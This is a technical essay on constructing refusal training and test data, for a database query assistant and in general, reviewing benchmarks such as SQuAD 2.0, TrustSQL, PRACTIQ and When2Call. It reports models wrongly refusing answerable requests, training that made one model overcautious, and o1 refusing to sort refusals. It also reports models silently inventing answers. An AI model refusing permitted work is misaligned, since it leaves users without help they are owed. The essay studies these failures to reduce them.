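Policy refusals are easier to find in logs, because people ask deployed assistants for harmful things and the assistants sometimes refuse. Liu and colleagues' public collections contain both toxic requests and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. A developer can label these requests against a policy and keep or rewrite the responses, unless ordinary data cleaning has already removed the requests. Hong and colleagues deleted sexual, violent and other harmful content before they built their benchmark. This is sensible for measuring everyday user experience, but it would remove many of the requests a refusal dataset needs.

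Privacy limits what developers can keep. Hong and colleagues used logs only from people who had opted in, and removed identifying details with rules and a model that ran on their own systems. Liu and colleagues warn that training on human conversations can still leak private information. Requiring consent may also skew the sample, since someone planning to misuse an assistant has little reason to volunteer their logs. Some requests are harmful because of the details that anonymization removes. If a user asks for the home address of a named ex-partner, deleting the name and the relationship may leave what looks like an ordinary address search. A developer could substitute an invented name and keep the relationship, but the example would then be partly synthetic.

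## Refusal examples written by people

A developer who can't get enough refusals from the log can pay people to write them. Obviously impossible requests are easy to think of but teach a model little. A segmentation skill could learn to decline questions about tomorrow's weather and still write a query for customers who are doctors when the data doesn't record occupation. Annotators have to write requests that look answerable but aren't, and someone else has to check them.

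### Writing a question that has no answer

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) describes how paid workers wrote unanswerable questions for SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about short passages. Each worker saw a paragraph with some answerable questions and wrote up to five new questions that could not be answered from the paragraph. Each new question had to mention people, places or things from the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a phrase that looked like an answer, which the worker highlighted.

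The workers' tutorial starts with a question that the paragraph answers: what is decentralization according to the United Nations Development Programme? It then replaces the UN body with "the local government", which the paragraph mentions but gives no view for, so the UN's definition becomes a plausible wrong answer.

Both rules prevent shortcuts. If the unanswerable questions shared no words with the paragraph, a model could detect them by vocabulary alone. If a question asked for a company and the paragraph named none, the model could refuse without understanding the question or the paragraph. About half of the wrong answers that models and people gave to unanswerable questions matched the highlighted plausible answer.

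To check the development and test sets, other workers answered all the questions, with answerable and unanswerable ones shuffled together. Each question got 4.8 responses on average, and a majority vote decided the answer. This is a stronger check than asking someone whether they agree that a question has no answer, because a checker who finds an answer has proved the writer wrong. For Sidekick, a second annotator could take the shop's schema and a mix of answerable and unanswerable requests, and try to write a query for each.

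Some errors remained. Rajpurkar and colleagues read 100 supposedly unanswerable questions from the development set and found that 7 had answers. The training set, with 43,498 unanswerable questions, did not go through the second round. If the same error rate applies there, about 3,000 examples train a model to refuse questions it should answer.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) used a stricter check. Three analysts independently judged 2,858 questions from websites such as Quora, and only the 1,032 that all three considered unanswerable went into the dataset. This probably made the labels cleaner, but the discarded questions are likely to include many borderline cases, which a model most needs to be trained on.

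### Collecting people's mistakes

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) presents CLINC150, a dataset for assistants that support a fixed list of tasks, or "intents". It has 22,500 requests covering 150 intents, such as transferring money or updating a to-do list, and 1,200 that such an assistant could not fulfil because they match none of the intents, such as "how are my sports teams doing". Some of the 1,200 came from workers who were trying to write requests for a supported intent but made a mistake. The rest came from prompts on topics the researchers had found on Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere.

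Only about 69% of the requests from those prompts were out of scope. With 150 intents, a writer trying to ask for something unsupported can easily ask for something the assistant does support. Someone who knew the whole list therefore had to check every request. Larson and colleagues also took no more than four requests from any prompt and put all of a prompt's requests in the same set (training, validation or test), so that a model could not score well by recognizing near-copies.

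*EHRSQL* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) also relies on mistakes. The researchers polled 222 staff at a South Korean university hospital on what they would ask a voice assistant that could read patient records. The staff, who did not see the database schema, supplied 1,742 questions. The researchers turned the usable ones into 174 answerable templates, with blanks for details such as the patient or drug. Another 56 templates came from questions that the database could not answer, such as those about a drug's side effects or a patient's next appointment. Paraphrasing these 56 and filling in the blanks produced roughly 1,900 test and validation questions.

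These unanswerable questions came from people who wanted the information, which makes them more realistic than most. But the poll had given the staff examples of what not to ask, including questions that needed outside medical knowledge, so only people who ignored or misunderstood this advice contributed unanswerable questions. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling*, blame these errors for the questions' limited diversity. A developer who wants refusal examples should leave such advice out.

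### Asking about columns that do not exist

*TrustSQL* is the closest of these datasets to the doctors problem. It tests models that translate ordinary questions into SQL, the standard database query language. Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024) wrote most of its 2,470 infeasible questions themselves. They started from existing datasets about flights, university courses and hospital records, plus Spider, which covers many subjects.

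For three of the five question types, the writer imagines a column that the database lacks and asks about it as though it were there. (Earlier datasets had deleted or altered real columns instead.) The imaginary column can be:

- **Similar in wording to a real one.** A database about a dog kennel records the ages of dogs but not of the professionals who look after them, so the writer asks about a professional's age.
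- **A natural fit to the schema.** A table of songs could easily include each song's duration but doesn't. The doctors request belongs here, since an occupation field would sit comfortably beside a customer's city and language.
- **Unrelated.** The writer takes a column at random from another database, such as a product category, and adds it to a database about battles.

The other two types don't need an imaginary column. For requests beyond what SQL can do, the researchers listed 27 tasks, including web searches and anomaly detection, and wrote questions that applied them to real columns. GPT-4 wrote the questions that need outside knowledge and reviewed the ones people had written, so even this dataset isn't purely human work.

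The table gives an example of each type from a database about orchestras. The last column shows the percentage of each type that GPT-4o labeled infeasible when sorting questions into feasible and infeasible, pooled across all the databases.

| Type | Example | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Similar wording | "What is the average attendance capacity for all the shows?" | 87% |
| Natural fit | "Which orchestra has the most members?" | 87% |
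| Unrelated | "What aircraft does Charles Dutoit own?" | 99% |
| Beyond SQL | "Identify the top three significant features that influence attendance." | 96% |
| Outside knowledge | "What advantages does diversity bring to an orchestra?" | Over 99% |

The questions about unrelated columns were easy, and a developer could probably write fewer of them. Natural fits were hardest in the hospital database, where GPT-4o caught only 73%. A model missed one in the attendance question, where the database records how many people attended each show but not how many the venue could hold. The model averaged the attendance figures and returned 1,326.4. This silent failure is arguably worse than the empty list of doctors, because a precise number looks more like an answer.

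Lee and colleagues put every infeasible question in the test set because deployed models encounter such questions unexpectedly. This also means a model can't learn the writers' habits from the training set and exploit them in the test. EHRSQL also has no unanswerable questions in its training set. CLINC150 provides 100 out-of-scope requests for training, but *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) moved all 1,200 out-of-scope requests into the test set because its method didn't use them in training.

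This is a sensible way to measure how a model handles surprises. But a developer who already knows that merchants ask for missing fields has no reason to leave the model unprepared. For that developer, TrustSQL's method is more useful than its data. One group could write the training examples and another the test, using different imaginary columns.

### How models did, and how they do now

| Dataset | Who wrote the unanswerable requests | Number | Early result |
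|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Paid online workers | 53,775 | Best model 66.3, people 89.5 |
| CLINC150 | Paid online workers | 1,200 | Best system caught 66% |
| EHRSQL | Hospital staff, with paraphrases by others | 56 templates | 89.9 with refusals, 76.6 without |
| TrustSQL | The researchers, with GPT-4 | 2,470 | GPT-4o caught 94% |

The scores can't be compared because they measure different things. The SQuAD 2.0 score gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one and full credit for abstaining when there is none. A model that always abstained would get 48.9. The EHRSQL score, given here for one of the dataset's two databases, combines the share of attempted questions answered correctly with the share of answerable questions answered correctly. The researchers got 89.9 by setting the model to refuse when it was unsure, and they chose the cut-off knowing that a third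 of the validation questions were unanswerable, a proportion nobody would know for a live assistant.

GPT-4o scored 94%, but it also wrongly refused 8% of the feasible questions overall and 27% of those from Spider. Its task was easier than that of Sidekick's model, because it only had to classify each question and its prompt included examples of both feasible and infeasible ones.

These results date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models have replaced the ones tested, but broader tests from 2025 still found problems. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, gave 20 leading models questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. They concluded that abstention was unsolved and that larger models did little better. Training models to reason worsened abstention by 24% on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning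 models have some internal grasp of whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. If so, refusal examples may need to teach models how to respond to impossible requests more than how to recognize them.

Database questions also remained difficult. *SCARE* (Lee, Chay and Choi, 2025) tested systems that check a query before it runs and either correct it or reject the question. The systems had trouble recognizing subtle ambiguity and showed a trade-off between classifying questions and correcting queries. GPT-4o drafted the benchmark's new unanswerable questions, and people only checked and filtered them.

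There seem to be no published results on these four datasets for the frontier models of late 2026. Researchers still use CLINC150, but sometimes only part of it. According to *Agentic Clustering* (2026), two earlier papers that used language models to group CLINC150 requests by intent discarded the out-of-scope requests, much as a success filter would.

### Paying people to beat the model

Writers who follow a recipe may produce requests that the model already refuses. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) paid people to find a model's mistakes, and paid the most for mistakes it made with high confidence. Their models classified web pages, one for hate speech and one for adult content, but the method would also suit refusals.

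It took them several attempts to get the incentives right:

1. Workers submitted web addresses for a tiny fee, plus up to 50 cents for each one that the model misclassified. They had to wait minutes or hours for human judges to confirm the result, so they couldn't tell how well they were doing.
2. The system then showed the model's verdict immediately. Workers went for the easiest errors, harmless pages that the model had flagged, when the researchers mainly wanted hateful pages that it had missed. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the model was wrong.
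3. The researchers split the task in two, one for each kind of error, and could then quickly reject irrelevant submissions.
4. Finally, they tied the bonus to the model's confidence. A worker earned the full 50 cents only for a page that the model had got wrong with nearly complete certainty.

In the final version, 27% of the submissions to the hate-speech task were errors, compared with 9% of pages in a sample that deliberately included many uncertain cases. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. The model had been fully confident in a quarter of the errors that workers found. These errors also had enough in common for a new model to learn from them, so they weren't just oddities. But most submissions were not errors, so the human judges were essential.

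For Sidekick, workers could get a test shop and a bonus for each impossible request that the model answered with a query. False refusals would need a separate task, or workers would drift towards whichever error was easier to produce. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a more directed version, in which workers see a simple rule that approximates the model's confident decisions and try to find cases where it fails. One such rule for Sidekick might be "if the merchant names a group of people, search the customer tags", and the doctors request would be an easy counterexample.

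### Costs and habits

Checking a question can cost more than writing it. SQuAD 2.0's workers earned $10.50 an hour and were supposed to spend seven minutes on each paragraph, or about 25 cents per question if they wrote all five. Checkers earned the same wage and were supposed to spend a minute per question, so the average of 4.8 responses per question cost about 84 cents. Capability refusals are cheaper in one respect because nobody has to write a query for them. For EHRSQL, four graduate students spent five months writing queries for the answerable questions. However, these datasets mostly supply a label such as "unanswerable", so someone still has to write the reply that a training example needs. For example, the reply might say that Shopify doesn't store occupations and, ideally, suggest what the merchant could do instead.

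Writers also reuse the same words and phrases. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), including two of EHRSQL's creators, report in *Towards Unbiased Evaluation of Detecting Unanswerable Questions in EHRSQL* that some words and short phrases were much more common in the dataset's unanswerable questions. "Department" appeared in 39 unanswerable questions and one answerable one. "Phone" appeared in 21 and none. When they set a model to avoid nearly all wrong answers, it scored 22.3 on the test set. Adding a crude filter for these phrases raised the score to 93.2. They then moved most of the questions with these phrases into a new test set, so that a filter built on the validation set would miss them. On this test set, the filter raised the score only from 60.0 to 62.1.

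Some of these cues are legitimate. If a hospital database has no phone numbers, refusing every request for one is correct. But a model that learns to refuse whenever it sees the word "phone" will be wrong once somebody adds a phone column. Similarly, a model that always refuses requests for doctors will wrongly refuse a merchant who has an occupation field. Yang and colleagues suggest writing answerable questions that use the same words. For Sidekick, that would mean pairing the doctors request with a shop that has an occupation field.

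Another problem is that the writer knows the answer is "no" before writing the question. Someone who starts from a missing occupation column will probably write a question about occupations. A merchant starts from a goal, and might ask whom to invite to a talk on medical billing. Answering that requires the same missing column, even though the merchant doesn't mention occupations.

Finally, most people who write refusal examples aren't users, and real users' queries are messier. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) examined 100 unanswerable queries that people had typed into a search engine and found that 20 weren't questions, including "all I want for christmas is you mariah carey tour". Other real questions are unanswerable because of the system rather than the wording. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) includes cases where the answer was on the web but the system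 had failed to retrieve the right article. A writer who looks only at the question would have no reason to mark it for refusal.

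## Refusal examples made by altering answerable requests

A developer can also make a refusal example from an existing request that has a known correct response. The developer removes something the response depends on and replaces the response with a refusal. The request keeps the wording of the person who typed it. A developer could therefore use Shopify's tens of thousands of successful queries to make thousands of refusal examples.

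### Deleting a field

Suppose a merchant asks for customers who spent over $500 last month, and the log pairs the request with this query:

`orders_placed MATCHES (sum_amount > 500, date >= -1m)`

A program can read which fields the query uses, so it can choose one to delete without understanding the request. If it deletes `sum_amount` from the schema, no query can answer the request correctly. The new response might be: "I can't filter by spending in a particular month, because the order data doesn't include amounts. I can find customers who placed an order last month." The program can name the missing field because it deleted that field.

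After the deletion, a model could still wrongly answer with `amount_spent > 500`. This query would run because Shopify has a separate attribute for the total a customer has spent, but it ignores "last month". A model learns more from an example like this than from one in which nothing in the schema resembles the request.

The same request can also produce a control, in which the program deletes a field that the query doesn't use and keeps the query as the response:

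| Version | Schema | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Complete | The query |
| Altered | No `sum_amount` | A refusal that mentions order amounts |
| Control | No `amount_spent` | The query |

This works only if the model sees the schema along with the request. Otherwise all three versions look the same, and training would push the model towards refusing a third of the time. The logged query also has to be correct. If `customer_tags CONTAINS 'doctor'` is logged as a success, the control will train the model to repeat the bad query, and the altered version will train it to cite missing tags as the reason for refusing, even though tags couldn't have answered the request anyway.

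### The incomplete-schema shortcut

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Did You Ask a Good Question?*, show why the controls matter. Their benchmark, TriageSQL, has about 390,000 questions from some 20 existing datasets. Given a question and a database schema, a model has to label the question as answerable or as one of four unanswerable types. To make questions with missing information, they started with answerable ones and randomly removed from the schema one to three columns that the SQL query mentioned. For example, they removed the "nation" column for a question about which nation Danilo Di Luca comes from.

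They expected that a model might learn to spot incomplete schemas, so they also removed one to three unused columns from the schemas of some answerable questions. They then used RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to compare this dataset with a version without these controls. The F1 score is 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of questions given a label that were labeled correctly, and recall R is the share of questions with that true label that the model identified.

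| Question type | Controls | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | No | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Missing information | Yes | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Answerable | No | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Answerable | Yes | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

Without the controls, a schema with a missing attribute always comes with an unanswerable question, so a model can do well without checking whether the question needs that attribute. Shopify's schema has 33 attributes. If every refusal example had 32 and every other example had 33, a model could get a perfect score by counting. Real merchants would always have all 33, so the model would never refuse their queries, and the problem with the doctors query would return. A test set made in the same way would not reveal this. With the controls, incomplete schemas appear under both labels, so a model can't decide whether to refuse by counting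 attributes.

The fall from 0.74 to 0.49 doesn't measure the shortcut exactly, because Zhang and colleagues changed the evaluation questions along with the training data. The controls make the test harder even for a model that takes no shortcuts. Training a model without controls and testing it on data that includes them would measure the shortcut better, but they don't report doing this. The 0.74 is still probably too high, because a model could partly pass that test by detecting gaps.

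They also made a test set of 2,500 questions, 500 of each type, which two students picked and two others confirmed:

| Type | Main source | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable for a database | Small talk and web questions with a random schema | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Missing information | Deleted columns or passages | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Ambiguous | Vague wording or overlapping column names | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
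| Beyond ordinary SQL | Statements about a table | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Answerable | Existing text-to-SQL questions | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

The model recognized only about 45 of the 500 ambiguous questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these are inherently hard, but the training data had only 956 of them, compared with up to 10,000 of each other type. The high score for questions beyond SQL may reflect another shortcut, since most of the source material for that type was statements, which a model can tell from questions by their form. The low precision on answerable questions implies that the model classified roughly 640 of the 2,000 unanswerable ones as answerable. Newer models would presumably do much better, but they can also learn shortcuts such as counting columns.

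In *LatentRefusal*, Ren, Hu and colleagues (2026) train a small add-on to look for mismatches between question and schema in the model's internal activations. It predicts whether a question is answerable before the model writes any SQL. The add-on also learns from labelled examples, so it could pick up the same shortcut if those examples lacked controls.

### Changing the question as well

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *PHOTON*, altered both questions and schemas to train a database assistant to recognize questions it couldn't translate into SQL. They used three kinds of change:

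- **Swap a phrase in the question.** "How many conductors are there?" becomes a question about soloists, which the database doesn't cover.
- **Drop a phrase from the question.** "How many countries exist?" loses the word "countries".
- **Drop a column from the schema.** A question about the surface area of Caribbean countries stays the same, but the surface-area column goes.

Zeng and colleagues then translated the altered questions into Chinese and back to smooth out the grammar. This turned "How many exist?" into the more natural "How many are there?" It worked less well on a question about the official language of the country whose head of state is Beatrix, which became "What are the people in the country where Beatrix is located?" A model could learn to reject questions like that for being clumsy. To prevent this, they repeatedly refined the set to make the altered questions harder for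 simple classifiers to identify by style.

This produced 5,330 untranslatable questions. Photon classified 87.6% of the development set correctly, compared with 66.6% for a simpler model. Labeling every question translatable would have been 63% accurate, so the simpler model had learned very little. However, Zeng and colleagues' list of changes doesn't include deleting unused columns, so some of Photon's accuracy may come from the incomplete-schema shortcut.

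Dong, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *PRACTIQ*, made a wider range of changes, mostly to the database, and turned each altered question into a conversation. The first four categories below are unanswerable and the last four are ambiguous:

| Category | Change | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Missing output column | Delete the column that holds the answer | 482 |
| Missing filter column | Delete the column that the query filters on | 236 |
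| Missing value | Delete the value that the question names | 170 |
| Unsupported join | Add tables with no link to the existing ones, for a question that needs both | 213 |
| Ambiguous output column | Replace "capacity" with "standing capacity" and "seating capacity" | 171 |
| Ambiguous filter column | Replace the filter column with two similar ones | 105 |
| Ambiguous value | Replace "chemistry" with "organic chemistry" and "physical chemistry" | 122 |
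| Ambiguous criterion | Reword the question with a vague term such as "young" | 303 |

The process has three stages:

1. A program reads the original query to find the columns and values it uses, and the database or question is changed to suit the category, often with a language model's help.
2. The conversation is written partly in reverse. A template or a language model supplies the assistant's first response, which explains the problem. A program then produces a final query that works on the altered database, and a language model writes the user message that leads to it.
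3. A language model makes the conversation sound more natural and explains the query's results.

Automatic checks discard queries that don't run and examples that don't fit their category. Database experts reviewed 20 examples from each category and agreed with the intended label about 94% of the time.

In one conversation, a user asks for the name of the airport with the code AKO. The assistant replies that the schema has no airport names, and the user asks for the country instead. Dong and colleagues criticize an earlier dataset for responses such as "Sorry, I can't answer this question using SQL", which don't explain the refusal and may discourage a follow-up.

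Not all of these categories suit Sidekick. A missing value rarely calls for a refusal there, because an empty segment can be the right response, as with the search for customers in Iceland.

Dong and colleagues also tried an existing text-to-SQL method, DIN-SQL, on some of the altered questions. In 23 of 51 cases with a missing output column, it wrote a query as if the column were still there. They think this may be because the examples in its prompt were all answerable. If so, a few prompt examples without refusals can have much the same effect as Shopify's tens of thousands of examples. The other 28 queries were also wrong, and any that ran would have been silent failures. Dong and colleagues didn't fine-tune a model on PRACTIQ, so they didn't measure how well it works as training data.

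Matched pairs can also be made by starting with a request that should be refused and altering it so that it can be answered. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, used templates such as "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" One version names a target that doesn't exist, which calls for a knowledge refusal, and another names a real but sensitive target, which calls for a policy refusal. Each has a control that swaps in a harmless, answerable target. Of the 269 sets of four that passed earlier checks, they kept the 213 in which all six of their models refused and answered as intended. This filter suits their study of how refusal works inside a model. A developer building a training set would instead want the sets that models got wrong, because the six models already handled these 213 correctly.

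### Removing tools and passages

For a model that uses tools, the equivalent of deleting a column is deleting the tool that the correct response calls. *Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) did this to 7,500 examples and replaced each response with an empty list of calls. *APIGen* (2024) describes 8,000 similar examples, some missing a tool and others missing a required parameter.

An empty list of tool calls is not always a complete response, because the model can sometimes answer without a tool. Lin and colleagues give the example of the question "What is 1 + 2?" and a single tool that multiplies. The model is right not to call the tool, but it should answer "3" rather than refuse.

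They also found that models relied heavily on the names of tools and parameters. A model fine-tuned on thousands of queries containing `sum_amount` might likewise keep writing it after the field is removed. To reduce this reliance, Lin and colleagues replaced the names with random strings during training, so that the model had to use the descriptions.

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that also tests whether models avoid calling irrelevant tools. The current version has 1,124 questions of this kind, according to EvalScope's *bfcl v4*. Ross and colleagues point out that the tools in these tests often have little to do with the question, which makes the mismatch easy to spot. They also note that the tests check only whether the model makes a call, so a model that makes up an answer instead would pass.

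For their own benchmark, When2Call, Ross and colleagues mostly left the tools in place and changed the question. They first removed questions a model could answer without tools, which avoids the "1 + 2" problem. They then gave a language model a tool's description and asked for a related question the tool couldn't answer. For examples where the model should ask a follow-up question, they picked a required parameter and had the language model rewrite the original question without it. One ordinary tool call could therefore yield three examples: the original call, a request for clarification and a refusal. They estimated that 92% of the questions were good quality.

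Training on similar data worked but had some side effects. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model. Preference training uses a right and a wrong response to the same question to train the model to favour the right one.

| Training | Tool calls when no tool was available | Accuracy when a call was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool-use data | 19% | 62.2% |
| With When2Call examples, supervised | 7.0% | 57.5% |
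| With When2Call examples, preference | 1.2% | 62.5% |

Supervised training made the model too cautious, while preference training avoided this. A smaller model lost some accuracy either way.

Refusing is still much harder when the wrong tool looks like the right one. In *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with up to 14 billion parameters. When questions were paired with random tools, the models made a wrong call at most 0.16% of the time. With tools that did the wrong job but took the same inputs, the rate rose to between 10.5% and 41.9%, depending on the model. One such question asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store, and the only tool checks Nintendo Switch games by title and region. As Liu and colleagues added more matching inputs, the rate of wrong calls reached 90.4% for one model.

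To check that the matching inputs caused the wrong calls, they replaced one of the tool's parameters with one that the question didn't fill. Wrong calls then fell by 58% for one model and 83% for another. These were small models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the rates may not apply to larger ones. But the doctors query fits the pattern, since a tag search accepts any text. A developer who deletes the right tool or field should therefore keep the ones most similar to it, as the spending example keeps `amount_spent`.

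For a system that answers from retrieved documents, the developer deletes the passage that contains the answer. Zhang and colleagues did this with nearly 40,000 questions that needed both a table and a paragraph from Wikipedia. As a control, the developer should also remove an unneeded passage from some answerable questions, or the model may learn to refuse whenever it sees fewer passages than usual.

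### Where deletion fails

Some altered requests can still be answered with a different query. If a merchant asks for customers who have spent over $500 in total, the obvious query is `amount_spent > 500`. If that attribute is deleted, `orders_placed MATCHES (sum_amount > 500)` would presumably return the same customers. Labeling the altered request with a refusal would teach the model to refuse requests it can answer. Similarly, PRACTIQ's reviewers sometimes judged an altered question answerable because another column seemed to provide the needed information.

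A developer can catch many of these cases because the original answer is known. A person or a strong model tries to write a query using only the altered schema, and the developer runs it on the original data. If the result matches the original answer, the request is probably still answerable, and the new query can replace the refusal. The match could be a coincidence, so it helps to repeat the test on data from several shops.

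A model may also be able to answer from its training, without the removed data. Many models will correctly give Danilo Di Luca's nationality as Italian without a "nation" column. Whether they should refuse depends on whether the system is supposed to answer only from its data. The same applies when a deleted passage states a well-known fact.

A more basic limit is that deletion can produce requests only for data that somebody once stored, such as order amounts or airport names, and not for data that nobody thought to store. TrustSQL gets around this with imagined columns. Deletion is also little help with policy refusals, where nothing is missing.

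Deleting merchants' own metafields might produce the doctors example, which deleting Shopify's standard attributes never will. If a merchant with an occupation field asks for doctors, the log should contain a correct query. Deleting the field from the schema turns that request into the refusal example Shopify lacked, and the altered schema matches that of any real shop without the field. Every real shop has order amounts, so the spending example can teach only the general habit of checking the schema. A developer with a similar log would do well to start with the metafields.

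## Refusal examples generated from categories and seed examples

A developer can also start from a list of reasons for refusing and have a language model write requests that fit each one. Unlike deleting fields, this works for policy refusals too, and it is fast enough to produce more than 100,000 examples. But because no user made these requests and no logged response shows whether they had an answer, the developer has to check that each one should be refused.

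The full process has seven steps, although few projects do all of them or keep to this order:

1. List the reasons for refusing.
2. Write or select a few seed examples for each reason.
3. Give a model a reason and some seeds, and have it write new requests.
4. Vary the wording.
5. Generate a refusal for each request.
6. Have a judge discard bad requests and bad refusals.
7. Remove near-duplicates.

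Von Recum and colleagues covered the widest range of reasons for refusing, including both "cannot" and "should not". CoCoNot, a 2024 dataset by Brahman and colleagues, also goes beyond safety, covering requests that are incomplete or that a model can't support, among others. IBM's *Safety Refusal* documents a tool that generates refusals from a written policy. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues turned harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses. In *Query Carefully* (2025), Saxer, Aigner and colleagues had GPT-4o draft unanswerable questions about a cancer research database.

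| Project | Output | What people did | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Recum and colleagues | 104,000 requests with refusals | Designed the categories and labelled 8,650 existing refusals | Tested classifiers, not an assistant |
| IBM | As many pairs as the user asks for | Write the policy and the seeds | None given |
| Maini and colleagues | Refusal dialogues based on web text | Wrote guidelines for the refusals | Successful attacks fell from 33.6% to 25.1% |
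| Saxer and colleagues | 80 questions | Reviewed and selected every question | Detection rose from about 37% to almost 80%, by prompting alone |

### Choosing the reasons

Von Recum and colleagues took their categories from earlier lists and from refusals they found in public training datasets. To find those refusals, they started with a few examples and converted every entry in the datasets into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They picked out the entries nearest to the known refusals, used a language model to confirm them, and repeated the search with the larger set. More than half of the 8,650 refusals came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A developer whose log contains a few refusals could search it the same way, but would tend to miss refusals that don't resemble the first few.

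The resulting list has 16 categories, 14 of which are reasons for refusing. The other two are "not a refusal" and an exception for transforming text that the user supplies, such as translating it.

| Branch | Reasons |
|---|---|
| Should not | The developer's instructions, the law, hazardous information, intellectual property, privacy, explicit or offensive content |
| Cannot | Unsupported input or output (such as images), insufficient skill, events after the training data ends, facts that nobody knows, facts missing from the training data, missing context, no personal identity (and so no favourite colour), a false premise |

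Von Recum and colleagues generated examples for 13 of these categories. They left out refusals based on the developer's instructions because a developer can forbid anything, which makes the category too open-ended to generate examples for. For a product like Sidekick, that category could matter more than most of the others.

None of the 13 fits the doctors request well, either. The nearest is probably unsupported input or output, which includes outside functions that the model can't call. A developer who adopted the list unchanged could generate thousands of refusals, none of them about a missing database field. Saxer and colleagues used narrower categories, such as missing columns and ambiguous values, based partly on an earlier study of more than 3,000 questions that a commercial database assistant had failed to answer. Shopify's discarded interactions could also be a source of such categories.

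Von Recum and colleagues divided their categories into 992 specific scenarios. They generated 8,000 examples per category, split evenly among its scenarios, or about 105 per scenario. The even split provides examples of reasons for refusing that are rare or absent in public data, such as chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for which they found no real refusals. But the proportions don't reflect how often each reason comes up.

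### Writing and varying the requests

For each scenario, the prompt described the categories leading to it and included requests the model had already written, presumably so that the model would write different ones. In IBM's example, the model gets three seed examples and has to write five new requests at a time. If all the seeds come from one person, the generated requests may reflect that person's habits. Using a model trained to refuse also skews the data towards harmful requests that the model is willing to write.

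Maini and colleagues took their topics from real web pages instead. They scored pages for harm from 0 to 5 and had a model turn those that scored 4 or 5 into conversations. The requests in these conversations were still invented.

Generated requests can also turn out to be answerable. Saxer and colleagues gave GPT-4o the database schema and reviewed every question themselves, yet the database had a suitable column for one of their 80 "unanswerable" questions. Other requests are unanswerable but unrealistic, such as "List all genes overexpressed in Martian cancer tissues." Having a second person or model try to answer each request, as in the SQuAD 2.0 project, would help here too.

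To add variety, von Recum and colleagues applied 14 changes to each request, such as making it longer or shorter, adding slang or spelling mistakes, moving it to another region, or inventing an earlier conversation. They also made five changes to each refusal, such as softening it or adding detail. They used every combination except one, so each original pair produced 69 versions, about 7.17 million in all. These versions add less variety than their number suggests, because they all derive from 104,000 requests and contain no new reasons for refusing.

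Some of these changes can also make the refusal wrong. One of von Recum and colleagues' examples of missing context is "Find the nearest restaurant", which the model can't answer without a location. A longer version, or one with an invented conversation before it, might mention where the user is. Similarly, something illegal in one region may be legal in another. Von Recum and colleagues don't describe checking for this, so a developer who copies the method should check whether each varied request should still be refused.

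### Writing the refusals

In IBM's tool, the policy specifies what each refusal may and may not contain. For requests about software exploits, the reply may politely decline and give general advice, such as changing passwords frequently, but may not include exploit code. Maini and colleagues gave their model more general guidelines, which say that the assistant should acknowledge the request without judging the user, say that it can't help, explain why, suggest an alternative where appropriate and remain respectful.

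Explaining the refusal also makes the data easier to check. Von Recum and colleagues found that many refusals in public datasets were a single sentence with no reason, so annotators had to guess the reason from the request. A generated refusal can include the reason because the prompt used to generate it already contains it.

The instructions that accompany a refusal example also matter. In an experiment from *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), only half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed this instruction from the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. It would also make sense to generate examples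 with the same system prompt that the live assistant will use.

### Filtering and removing duplicates

IBM uses a judge model called Granite Guardian twice, first to keep only requests that clearly break the policy and then to keep only replies that are safe. The first filter deliberately removes borderline requests, which reduces wrong labels but leaves the trained model with no examples near the boundary. The second checks that a reply contains nothing harmful, but not that it is a refusal, so a harmless reply on an unrelated topic would presumably pass. Capability refusals need a different check, because a reply that falsely claims the database lacks a field is still safe.

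Some models won't do the judging. When von Recum and colleagues tried to have OpenAI's o1 sort refusals by reason, it frequently refused.

To remove near-duplicates, IBM compares each new request with those already accepted, using a measure called ROUGE-L and a threshold of 0.7. In its usual form, the measure is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

where m and n are the numbers of words in the two requests and L is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, not necessarily side by side. "Find customers who are doctors" and "Find customers who are dentists" share four of their five words, so they score 8/10 = 0.8 and the filter drops one of them. "Which of my shoppers practise medicine?" has no words in common with either and stays, although it depends on the same missing field.

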